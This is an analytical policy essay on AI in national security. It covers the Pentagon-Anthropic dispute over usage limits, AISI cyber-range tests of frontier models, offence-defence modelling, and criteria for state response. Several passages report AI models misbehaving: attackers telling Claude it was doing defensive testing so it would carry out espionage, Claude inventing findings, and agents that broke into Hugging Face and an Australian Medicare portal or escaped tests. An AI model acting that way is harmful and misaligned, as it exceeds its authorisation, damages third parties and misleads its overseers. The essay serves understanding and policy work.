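Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These promises cover the decision but not the summaries and options that shape it, and outsiders can't check them by inspecting a model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that nobody yet has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not recommend a catastrophic escalation.

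The American promise has also lost some of its written support. The June memorandum cancelled a Biden administration memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes a 2024 framework that forbade agencies to remove humans from the president's nuclear decisions. The defence act for 2025 endorses the same principle, and a memorandum cannot repeal it. The case for a head of government's attention is strongest for nuclear use, because a military command that buys a faster warning tool can improve its own performance while raising the risk for everyone.

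### Who sets the limits?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a developer may limit the military's use of its model. The department had used Claude since March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, and in September 2025 it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Michael described wider limits on CNBC in November, saying Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

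The two remaining restrictions went further than the law. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions. American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine those records into a profile of almost anyone. A contract for all lawful uses could therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude.

When the talks failed, Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Hegseth's order also told military contractors to cut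 commercial ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon sent formal notices on 4 March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models running in national security systems, so it could not sabotage them remotely. She thought it inconsistent for the government to call the company dangerous days after trying to compel its help, and while still discussing work with its Mythos model.

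The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude stay in the model wherever it runs, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task the contract allowed. The judges accepted the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

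The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the decision does not bar other federal agencies from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the majority's reading could make almost any contractor a supply-chain risk. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

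The Pentagon has a serious argument that a unit in combat can't negotiate with a supplier, and that voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country fights. The June memorandum turned this argument into policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's approval, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

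Anthropic's side also makes a good argument that a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. Refusing to sell a product for a task it can't perform safely is ordinary engineering caution. This argument is weaker for surveillance, where the model might work very well and the dispute is about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens.

A victory for Anthropic would not settle that dispute. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its supplier, so it could buy from a company that restricts fewer uses or run an open-weight model without a supplier who could object. Only Congress could set a limit that applied to every model.

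## How capable models affect cyber attack and defence

Hacking is easier to test than military planning, because a programmer can find out in seconds whether an attack on software works. It is also easier to teach to a model, because a developer can let the model try an attack many times and reward the attempts that succeed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives two more reasons why AI affects cybersecurity so strongly. First, companies want models that write good software for ordinary customers, and a model that understands code well can also find flaws in it. Second, an attacker needs only a computer, whereas someone making a biological weapon also needs a laboratory.

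### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into a series of stages, which they call the kill chain. Versions differ in detail, but most include these:

| Stage | What the attacker does | What models have done |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns which machines and programs the target uses | Surveyed real targets and simulated networks |
| Entry | Exploits a software flaw, or uses a stolen password or a deceptive email | Found unknown flaws in real software and broken into a few real organisations |
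| Spread | Collects more passwords and moves from machine to machine | Taken over whole simulated networks, and done the same work in real intrusions |
| Theft or damage | Copies valuable data, or locks or breaks systems | Sorted stolen data by its value |

Until recently, most of these stages needed a skilled person to decide which machine to attack next or to work out why an attack had failed. The main exceptions were worms, programs that spread by themselves. Unlike a worm, which repeats the same technique on every machine it reaches, a model can read an error message and try something else. No single test covers all the stages, so the evidence on what models can do comes from tests that each cover only part of an attack.

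### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the later stages on cyber ranges, networks that experts build for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to one part and has to complete 32 steps to take over the rest, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

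In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole range in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three.

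The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. This range simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so its failure was never good evidence that models are weak against industrial equipment, though it had seemed to offer power and water companies some reassurance.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. A model that succeeds in three of them could have a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. The bigger limitation is that the ranges have no security staff watching for intruders, few of the usual tools for blocking them, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The experts who built the ranges also made sure that they could be completed. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has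 access, and that nobody yet knows how it would do against a well-defended one.

Alarms matter because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and failures have no consequences, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10). On a monitored network, the first failure may alert the defenders and end the attack. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that models' attacks were still noisy and fairly easy to detect, and that models did poorly when they had to manage several processes at once.

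The security company Irregular tests an earlier stage, finding a way in. Its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's newest model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

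GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. How hard a task seems to people is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will do on it. The results, along with the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into real companies during tests, suggest that the skills carry over from practice networks to real products.

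### How quickly are the models improving?

AISI also measures how long a task a model can handle. It rates each of its smaller hacking exercises by the time a human expert would need, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could handle was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. After a year, models would handle tasks almost three times as long at the slower rate and almost six times as long at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI does not know whether their results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

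The estimates have several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks but relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure its limit. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. The cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what an attacker who let the model run longer could achieve.

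The direction is more certain than the exact rate. If any one of the models before Mythos Preview is left out, the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI gets a similar figure, 4.2 months, from data collected by METR, a research organisation that measures models' general programming ability.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers can't monitor or ban people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and those people can often train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Defenders therefore have more time to prepare when open-weight models are further behind the best closed ones.

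In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished it six and seven times in ten.

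The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious result is the ability to run any code on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this for about 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 for none. K3's overall score of 32 percent came from less serious results, such as crashing the program.

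The testers switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison therefore shows which models are more skilled, but not which would be more useful to a criminal. The American models' safeguards are on for ordinary accounts, so a criminal who cannot get around them may get more help from K3. Moonshot has since released K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

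AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. K3 roughly fits this pattern, since it got about as far on the range in July as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. But K3 failed to run code on any of the ExploitBench tasks, which suggests that open-weight models had not yet made the jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April. Five allied intelligence services warned in June that broad access to such abilities was months away.

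Price also affects how many networks an attacker can target. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it against about 70 networks for the price of running Claude against one.

### Attacks in the field

The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected it in September 2025, disclosed it in November, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers built a system around Claude's coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive testing. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work against about thirty technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government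 bodies. It looked for flaws and exploited them, collected passwords, moved through networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote reports on its progress.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work. Their tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs, and the new element was that one system could run so many of them against so many targets. This is less alarming than the phrase "autonomous cyberattack" suggests, though a spy agency can accept a low success rate if each attempt costs very little.

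Criminals have used the same approach. In August 2025 Anthropic described a person who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health providers and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which sold the model, and outsiders cannot check them against its logs. They also cover only attackers who used a monitored service. Anyone running an open-weight model privately would leave no logs with a provider, so the known cases probably understate how common AI-assisted attacks are.

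Attackers have been exploiting software flaws sooner. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. VulnCheck found that, of the exploited flaws it tracked in the first half of 2025, attackers had used 32 percent by the day the flaws were publicly disclosed, up from 24 percent in 2024.

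Most of this change cannot be due to AI, because in 2023 models could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises. Attackers were already fast, but Murphy and Stone give good reasons to expect models to make them faster. A model can turn a public description of a flaw into a working attack, search the same program for similar flaws, and search internet scans to find who is exposed. The first is especially important because a patch has to reveal roughly where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then use it against everyone who has not yet installed the patch.

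### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same skills on their own software. In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a database program on most of the world's phones. Human reviewers had missed it, and the developers fixed it before releasing the affected version to the public. In July 2025 Google reported that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

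DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software and wrote repairs for 11. The average cost per task was about $152. The contest is the clearest evidence that AI can repair flaws and not just find them, though even here the systems repaired fewer flaws than they found.

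The following spring, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, and Mozilla made 271 repairs to Firefox with the model's help. Such counts are hard to compare, since many flaws are of little use to an attacker and a few are extremely dangerous. Firefox is also a favourable case, because Mozilla employs the people who can fix it and most copies of the browser update themselves, so a repair reaches users within days.

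Infosecurity Magazine reports that British officials used frontier AI in a series of internal events to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then patched. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the figure in a speech in October 2026. He also said that the government had cut the time it takes to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight, which he credited to a central monitoring service rather than frontier models.

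The second figure may be more important. Suppose a government discovers ten weaknesses a day. About 500 are open at any moment if each takes 50 days to fix, and about 80 if each takes eight. If the government doubled its rate of discovery but still took 50 days to fix each weakness, it would have about 1,000 known weaknesses open.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects tools that find software flaws to help both attackers and defenders, and considers the effect on the offence-defence balance (the relative ease of attack and defence) hard to predict. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) helps explain why, using a simple model of what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws in the same software.

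In their model, an attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has not found. The software has a fixed number of flaws, *N*. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random and independently of the other. The defender has then missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all the flaws, and on average also of the ones the attacker found. So the attacker can expect to have

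*zero-days = A × (N − D) / N*

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds the same share *x* of them. The formula becomes 100*x*(1 − *x*). If each side finds 10 percent, the attacker has 10 flaws, the defender will on average have found one of those, and 9 remain usable. If each finds half, the attacker has 50 and can use 25. If each finds 90 percent, the attacker has 90, but the defender has found 81 of them, so 9 remain usable.

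Better tools for both sides help the attacker at first, because when each side has found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further progress helps the defender, who leaves fewer and fewer for the attacker to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in a long front that an invader can break through, but a large enough army can cover the whole front.

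Nobody knows what share of the flaws in today's software each side has found. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD suggests that even careful defenders have missed many. The economist's ideal of two equally capable sides is also unrealistic, and companies that get a new model early can use it to fix flaws before attackers catch up. If defenders have found half of the 100 flaws and attackers only 10 percent, attackers can use 5 of the 50 that defenders missed, compared with 25 once they catch up. Restricting access for a few months can therefore help defenders, even if the restriction cannot last.

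Two of the assumptions affect which side gains. The first is that attackers and defenders find different flaws by chance. If both use the same few models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. The second is that nobody adds new flaws. Real programs change all the time, and people with no training now use AI to write software that goes into daily use. Andrew Lohn, whom Murphy and Stone quote, expects AI to create "a larger number of more complex products to defend". If new flaws appear faster than defenders can find the old ones, defenders may never reach the point where better tools favour them.

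In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask whether the balance favours attackers or defenders, since the term can refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how much they cost. He argues that the aim should be to shift the balance towards defence, wherever it stands now.

### When repair lags behind discovery

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw that the defender has found as a flaw that no longer matters. In practice, someone has to write a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Their model has no such delay, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that defenders repair only a share *r* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The number of usable flaws is then 100*x*(1 − *rx*):

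| Share of found flaws repaired | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 80 percent | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 |
| Half | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

When each side finds 90 percent of the flaws, the attacker has found 90, and the defender has found 81 of those but repaired only 40.5 on average, so 49.5 are still usable. If the defender repairs half of what it finds, raising the share each side finds from 50 to 90 percent increases the number of flaws the attacker can use from 37.5 to 49.5, whereas with complete repair that number falls from 25 to 9.

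Half is also the dividing line in this version of the model. If defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find, then once tools are good enough, further improvements on both sides help the defenders. If they repair half or less, better tools always help the attacker. Using the same AI models as the attacker makes little difference to a defender who can't keep up with repairs. If both sides found the same 90 flaws and the defender repaired half, the attacker could still use 45.

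Real repair rates may be close to that line. In 2025 the American company Verizon studied known flaws in firewalls and other equipment that connects a company's network to the internet. Companies fully fixed about 54 percent of these flaws over a year, taking a median of 32 days. Because *r* depends on how quickly attackers move as well as on how many flaws get fixed, these figures don't measure it, but they suggest that the bottom row of the table is much more realistic than the top one.

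The table counts usable flaws, which don't always lead to successful attacks. An attacker may need only one good flaw or several in a row, and a company with unpatched software can still catch an intruder by monitoring its network. AI may also speed up repair. DARPA's contest showed that writing a patch is already cheap, and models could also help test patches. Installing them is often the slowest part. A hospital can't restart a scanner's computer in the middle of the day, and a factory may depend on an old program that stops working after an update. Better models do not remove those delays, so whether AI benefits attackers or defenders may depend more on how quickly flaws are repaired than on how quickly they are found.

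### Organisations that cannot patch quickly

Murphy and Stone think the usual debate about attack and defence leaves out most organisations. A few "leading-edge" companies such as Google have large security teams and can use new tools as soon as they appear. "Trailing-edge" organisations run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

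In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers, locking their files and demanding a ransom. It spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, but the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom.

A model that finds new software flaws would not have helped the credit reporting company Equifax prevent its 2017 breach, because Equifax already knew about the flaw the attackers used. It learned in March that a free program it used for its websites had a serious flaw. Its staff finished patching within days but missed one old application, because the company had no complete list of the software it ran. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice them. Auditors had told Equifax years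 earlier to list all its software and automate its patching, but it had done neither.

Many trailing-edge organisations have avoided attacks because they were not worth a skilled criminal's time, but AI could change this. Suppose that one in twenty attempts to break into a dental practice succeeds and earns the criminal $20,000, for an average gain of $1,000 per attempt. A gang whose time costs $5,000 per attempt will leave the practice alone. If a model can make the attempt for $100, the practice becomes a profitable target, even though its defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone add that AI lets people with little training attempt such attacks, and that it may hide the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify culprits.

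Better defence elsewhere can leave these organisations more exposed. When a large software company fixes a flaw, the patch protects customers who install it promptly, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. A firm that installs no patches is therefore vulnerable to every flaw that either side has found. In the example with 100 flaws, that means 19 flaws when each side has found 10 percent, 75 when each has found half, and 99 when each has found 90 percent.

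The damage may be smaller than Murphy and Stone predict. Their forecast of a surge in attacks rests mostly on incentives, but criminals also need time to launder money and negotiate with victims, and AI may not speed up this work as much as the attacks themselves. Small firms increasingly rent software from large cloud companies, which install the patches for them. Some criminals may also hold back to avoid drawing the attention of a powerful government, though Murphy and Stone doubt this restraint would last if many more people could attack.

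None of this helps much with custom-built or ageing systems, which no large company patches. The Cipher Brief names hospitals, water and power utilities, ports and community banks as the most exposed, and notes that few people know how to direct a model inside a hospital network or a utility's control room. With free access to a frontier model, such an organisation might find a long list of flaws, but it would still need staff to decide which ones matter, money to replace equipment that nobody can update, and permission to switch systems off during the work.

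## Which cyber risks warrant a state response

Most cyber risk is the responsibility of whoever owns the computers. A shop that loses its sales records because it kept no backup bears the loss itself, so the government has no reason to step in. It may have a reason when a hospital cannot fix a known flaw in time, because patients bear the consequences. The test for which risks need a state response should not depend on how impressive the latest model is. American and British officials already rank cyber incidents on published scales, which provide most of such a test when combined with Ding and Dafoe's idea of an externality.

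### Four criteria

The state has a reason to act when much of the harm from a cyberattack falls on people who had no say in the security decisions. In May 2021 criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's computers through an old account protected only by a password. The company, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut its pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Petrol stations across the south-east ran dry, and drivers who had no say in how Colonial protected its accounts had to queue for fuel.

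The harm must also be severe. The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, published in 2016, has six levels, from 0 to 5. An incident counts as "significant" from level 3, where it will probably have a demonstrable effect on public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. Level 5 is an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or people's lives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has used six categories since 2018, numbered in the opposite direction:

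| Category | What the attack does | Who usually leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disrupts essential services for a sustained period or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers |
| 2 | Seriously affects central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population | NCSC |
| 3 | Seriously affects a large organisation or local government | NCSC |
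| 4 | Seriously affects a medium-sized organisation | NCSC or police |
| 5 | Hits a small organisation | Police |
| 6 | Hits an individual | Police |

The threshold for category 1 is very high. The NCSC put the 2017 WannaCry worm in category 2, although it forced English hospitals to cancel about 19,000 appointments, according to an official estimate.

Both scales rank incidents that have already begun. Anyone who applies them to a future risk has to judge which category an attack would fall into and how likely the attack is, and people can reasonably disagree about both. The American definition of a significant incident also covers a group of related incidents, so a thousand small attacks by one gang can qualify even if none would alone.

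Speed is the third criterion. Attackers can exploit a flaw within days of a patch's release, while many companies take a month to install the patch. But government offices patch slowly too, so speed is a reason for state action only where the state can slow attackers down or give defenders a head start.

Finally, some remedies are open only to a state. A bank may not hack the gang that robbed it, arrest its members or read intercepted messages. A security company could not lawfully delete intruders' programs from computers without the owners' permission, but in April 2021 a court allowed the FBI to do so on hundreds of American computers that ran Microsoft Exchange, an email system.

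To judge whether the public has a stake in a cyber risk, a government can consider how severe the harm would be and whether it would reach outsiders. It can then judge whether it could do much about the risk by considering how fast the harm would unfold and whether the response would need state tools.

### Why an armed attack is a much higher bar

A serious hack is almost never an act of war in law, though politicians sometimes call it one. The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other but lets a state defend itself by force against an "armed attack". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, judged by their scale and effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, adopts the same test. Its experts agreed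 that spying, stealing data and briefly interrupting non-essential services do not count as armed attacks.

They disagreed even about Stuxnet, a program that destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. All of them considered it a use of force, but only some considered it an armed attack.

The threshold is high because a state attacked above it may lawfully kill people in response. If every theft of government files counted, most large states would have legal grounds to bomb one another, since nearly all of them spy. An operation can therefore reach the top half of the British scale, and deserve a minister's full attention, without justifying any military response. Below the threshold, a government can still prosecute the attackers, disrupt their servers, impose sanctions or expel diplomats.

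### What OpenAI's thresholds measure

AI developers have their own scales. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

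A model rated High makes familiar attacks much easier to repeat, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical creates new ways to cause harm. OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing such a model, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company had used it.

Neither level measures harm, which depends on who can use the model and how well their targets are defended. A Critical model may never hurt anyone if it stays on a well-guarded server, and the criminals who stopped Colonial's pipeline needed only one password and no AI. OpenAI also wrote the definitions of both levels and decides which of its own models meet them.

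Capability thresholds are still useful to governments because they give early warning. A severity scale applies only once an attack has begun, when it is too late to consider whether a developer should guard its model better. But officials also need the other criteria to decide what to do, because a threshold only shows them where to look.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement about frontier models. Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* quotes their central claim: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agency heads expected models to exceed the industry's predictions and to change both attack and defence. They asked leaders to replace old systems, patch faulty software, limit access to the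 most important machines and use AI in their own defences.

The five countries' agencies had published joint warnings before, including one in April 2022 about Russian threats to critical infrastructure, though The Cipher Brief published a former intelligence official's view that this one was remarkable because he could not recall another. It was less common for the agencies' leaders to issue a general call to action in their own names, as they do in the text listed in NSA's *News & Highlights*.

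He also reported the main objection, from outside experts who had examined the models, that the threat was not wholly new. The agencies themselves conceded that their main remedies were familiar. The forecast is also hard to check, because "months" has no end date and the agencies did not specify a measurable level of capability. They may have had secret evidence, but the public cannot weigh it.

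The case for preparing is just as strong despite the experts' doubt. If old remedies work, a government has less reason to seek new powers and more reason to find out why so many organisations have not adopted them. The explanation differs by risk.

### Crime against small organisations

Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told CNN that large corporations already invest in security, while small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks". There is some evidence that criminals are automating their work. According to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026), Google's threat researchers reported in September that one group had used AI to set up and run a large campaign to steal login details in under six hours. The criminal who used Claude against at least 17 organisations is another example. There are no good figures on how many more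 victims there are because of AI, partly because many small firms never report an attack.

Customers and patients bear some of the harm, so the first criterion is partly met. Severity depends on how many attacks there are. On the British scale, an attack on one dental practice belongs in category 5, a matter for the police. If 10,000 practices each lost $50,000, the total would be $500 million and dental care might suffer across the country, but an officer recording any one of the attacks would not see a national problem. A government that counts only large incidents could miss this kind of harm.

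Most of the measures that would help are ordinary policy. Software makers can turn on updates and two-factor authentication by default, which protects customers who have no security staff. Police can seize servers and arrest gang members, although many of them live in countries that will not extradite them. A simple duty to report attacks would give officials the figures they lack. None of this requires control over frontier models, and limiting the newest ones would not stop criminals from using an open-weight model that is capable enough to attack a small business such as a dental practice.

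### Disruption of critical infrastructure

The case for a state response is much stronger where an attack could cut off power, water or medical care. Private companies own most infrastructure in the United States, and The Cipher Brief points out that their first duty is to their shareholders. A power company that spends another $10 million on security receives only part of the benefit, because its customers bear most of the losses from a blackout.

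Foreign states have shown that they want access to such systems. In August 2025 CISA (2025), the American cyber security agency, and other American and foreign agencies described a "deliberate and sustained campaign" by Chinese state hackers to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure. In 2026 the NSA and the FBI also warned about a China-linked group that was attacking military and infrastructure targets. American agencies had concluded in 2024 that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis and had been inside some networks for at least five years. China denies such accusations.

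The evidence that AI adds to this danger comes mostly from tests. Mythos Preview's success on AISI's simulated industrial network shows that a model can do some of the necessary work, but no defenders were watching the network. States with skilled hackers have also not needed such models. In December 2015, an attack widely attributed to Russia cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. AI could let less capable states and criminals try something similar, or let a capable state attack many utilities at once.

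The Ukrainian operators restored power within about six hours because they could drive to the substations and close the switches by hand. Preparing for this kind of recovery is a better policy than trying to guess which AI system an attacker will use. A government can require utilities to keep manual controls and spare parts, set minimum security standards, and pay for repairs that small water companies can't afford. It can also share secret intelligence about who is inside their networks and warn a foreign government of the consequences of an attack, which a private utility can't do. An attack on infrastructure is also the only risk on the list that could plausibly count as an armed attack in the legal sense, for example if hackers caused deaths by opening a dam.

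### Espionage at scale

Spying has always been a state responsibility, and AI changes the labor it requires more than its nature. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, Claude did most of the hands-on work of breaking in. Models can also help translate and analyze what is stolen. An agency that stole ten million messages used to be able to use only as many as its translators and analysts could get through.

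A break-in at a telephone company can harm people outside the company. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the country's largest carriers, taken call records and listened to some politicians' calls. The carriers' customers lost their privacy, as did anyone who had called them.

Strong evidence shows that such campaigns happen, but the evidence about AI's part in them is weaker. The Claude case rests on its developer's account, and Salt Typhoon did not need a frontier model. A large theft of government or telephone data could reach level 3 or 4 on the American scale through its effect on national security and foreign relations, even if every service kept running.

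The fitting response to cyber espionage is mostly more of what governments already do. They can catch spies, name the responsible state, notify victims of break-ins, and make carriers meet security standards. Developers can help by watching for spying campaigns on their own services, as Anthropic did. Threatening war would achieve little, and most governments would not want a rule against espionage that also bound them.

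### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026, two government investigations and several company disclosures concerned AI agents that broke into real systems without being asked to. This risk differs from the others, which begin with someone who wants to do harm.

*AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes break-ins by AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The first to come to light was at Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its computers. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, which happened during one of its safety exercises. The Anthropic models had escaped internal tests and broken into companies.

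The Australian case took longer to come out. In June, an OpenAI agent working on a research task got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. UA.News reports that OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Investigators found that the agent had not exposed patients' confidential data. The government took the portal offline and moved its contents somewhere safer.

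Neither breach would rank high on a severity scale, but the same behaviour in a hospital's live records could do far more damage. The evidence is also unusually good, because the company and its victims agree on the main facts. Yang Xiang, a professor of cybersecurity at Monash University, said that an agent must treat a closed door as a boundary, "not as a puzzle that needs to be solved". Developers reward agents for finishing difficult tasks, and an agent that finds a way around an obstacle during training may learn to treat security barriers the same way.

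Companies have reasons to fix this themselves, since customers don't want agents that commit crimes for them, but they have much less reason to report it quickly. At least two months passed between the Medicare breach and the first notice to Australia. If OpenAI knew earlier, a legal deadline would have shortened the delay. If it did not know, its monitoring had failed, and regulators would want to know that too. By comparison, European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data once they become aware of it.

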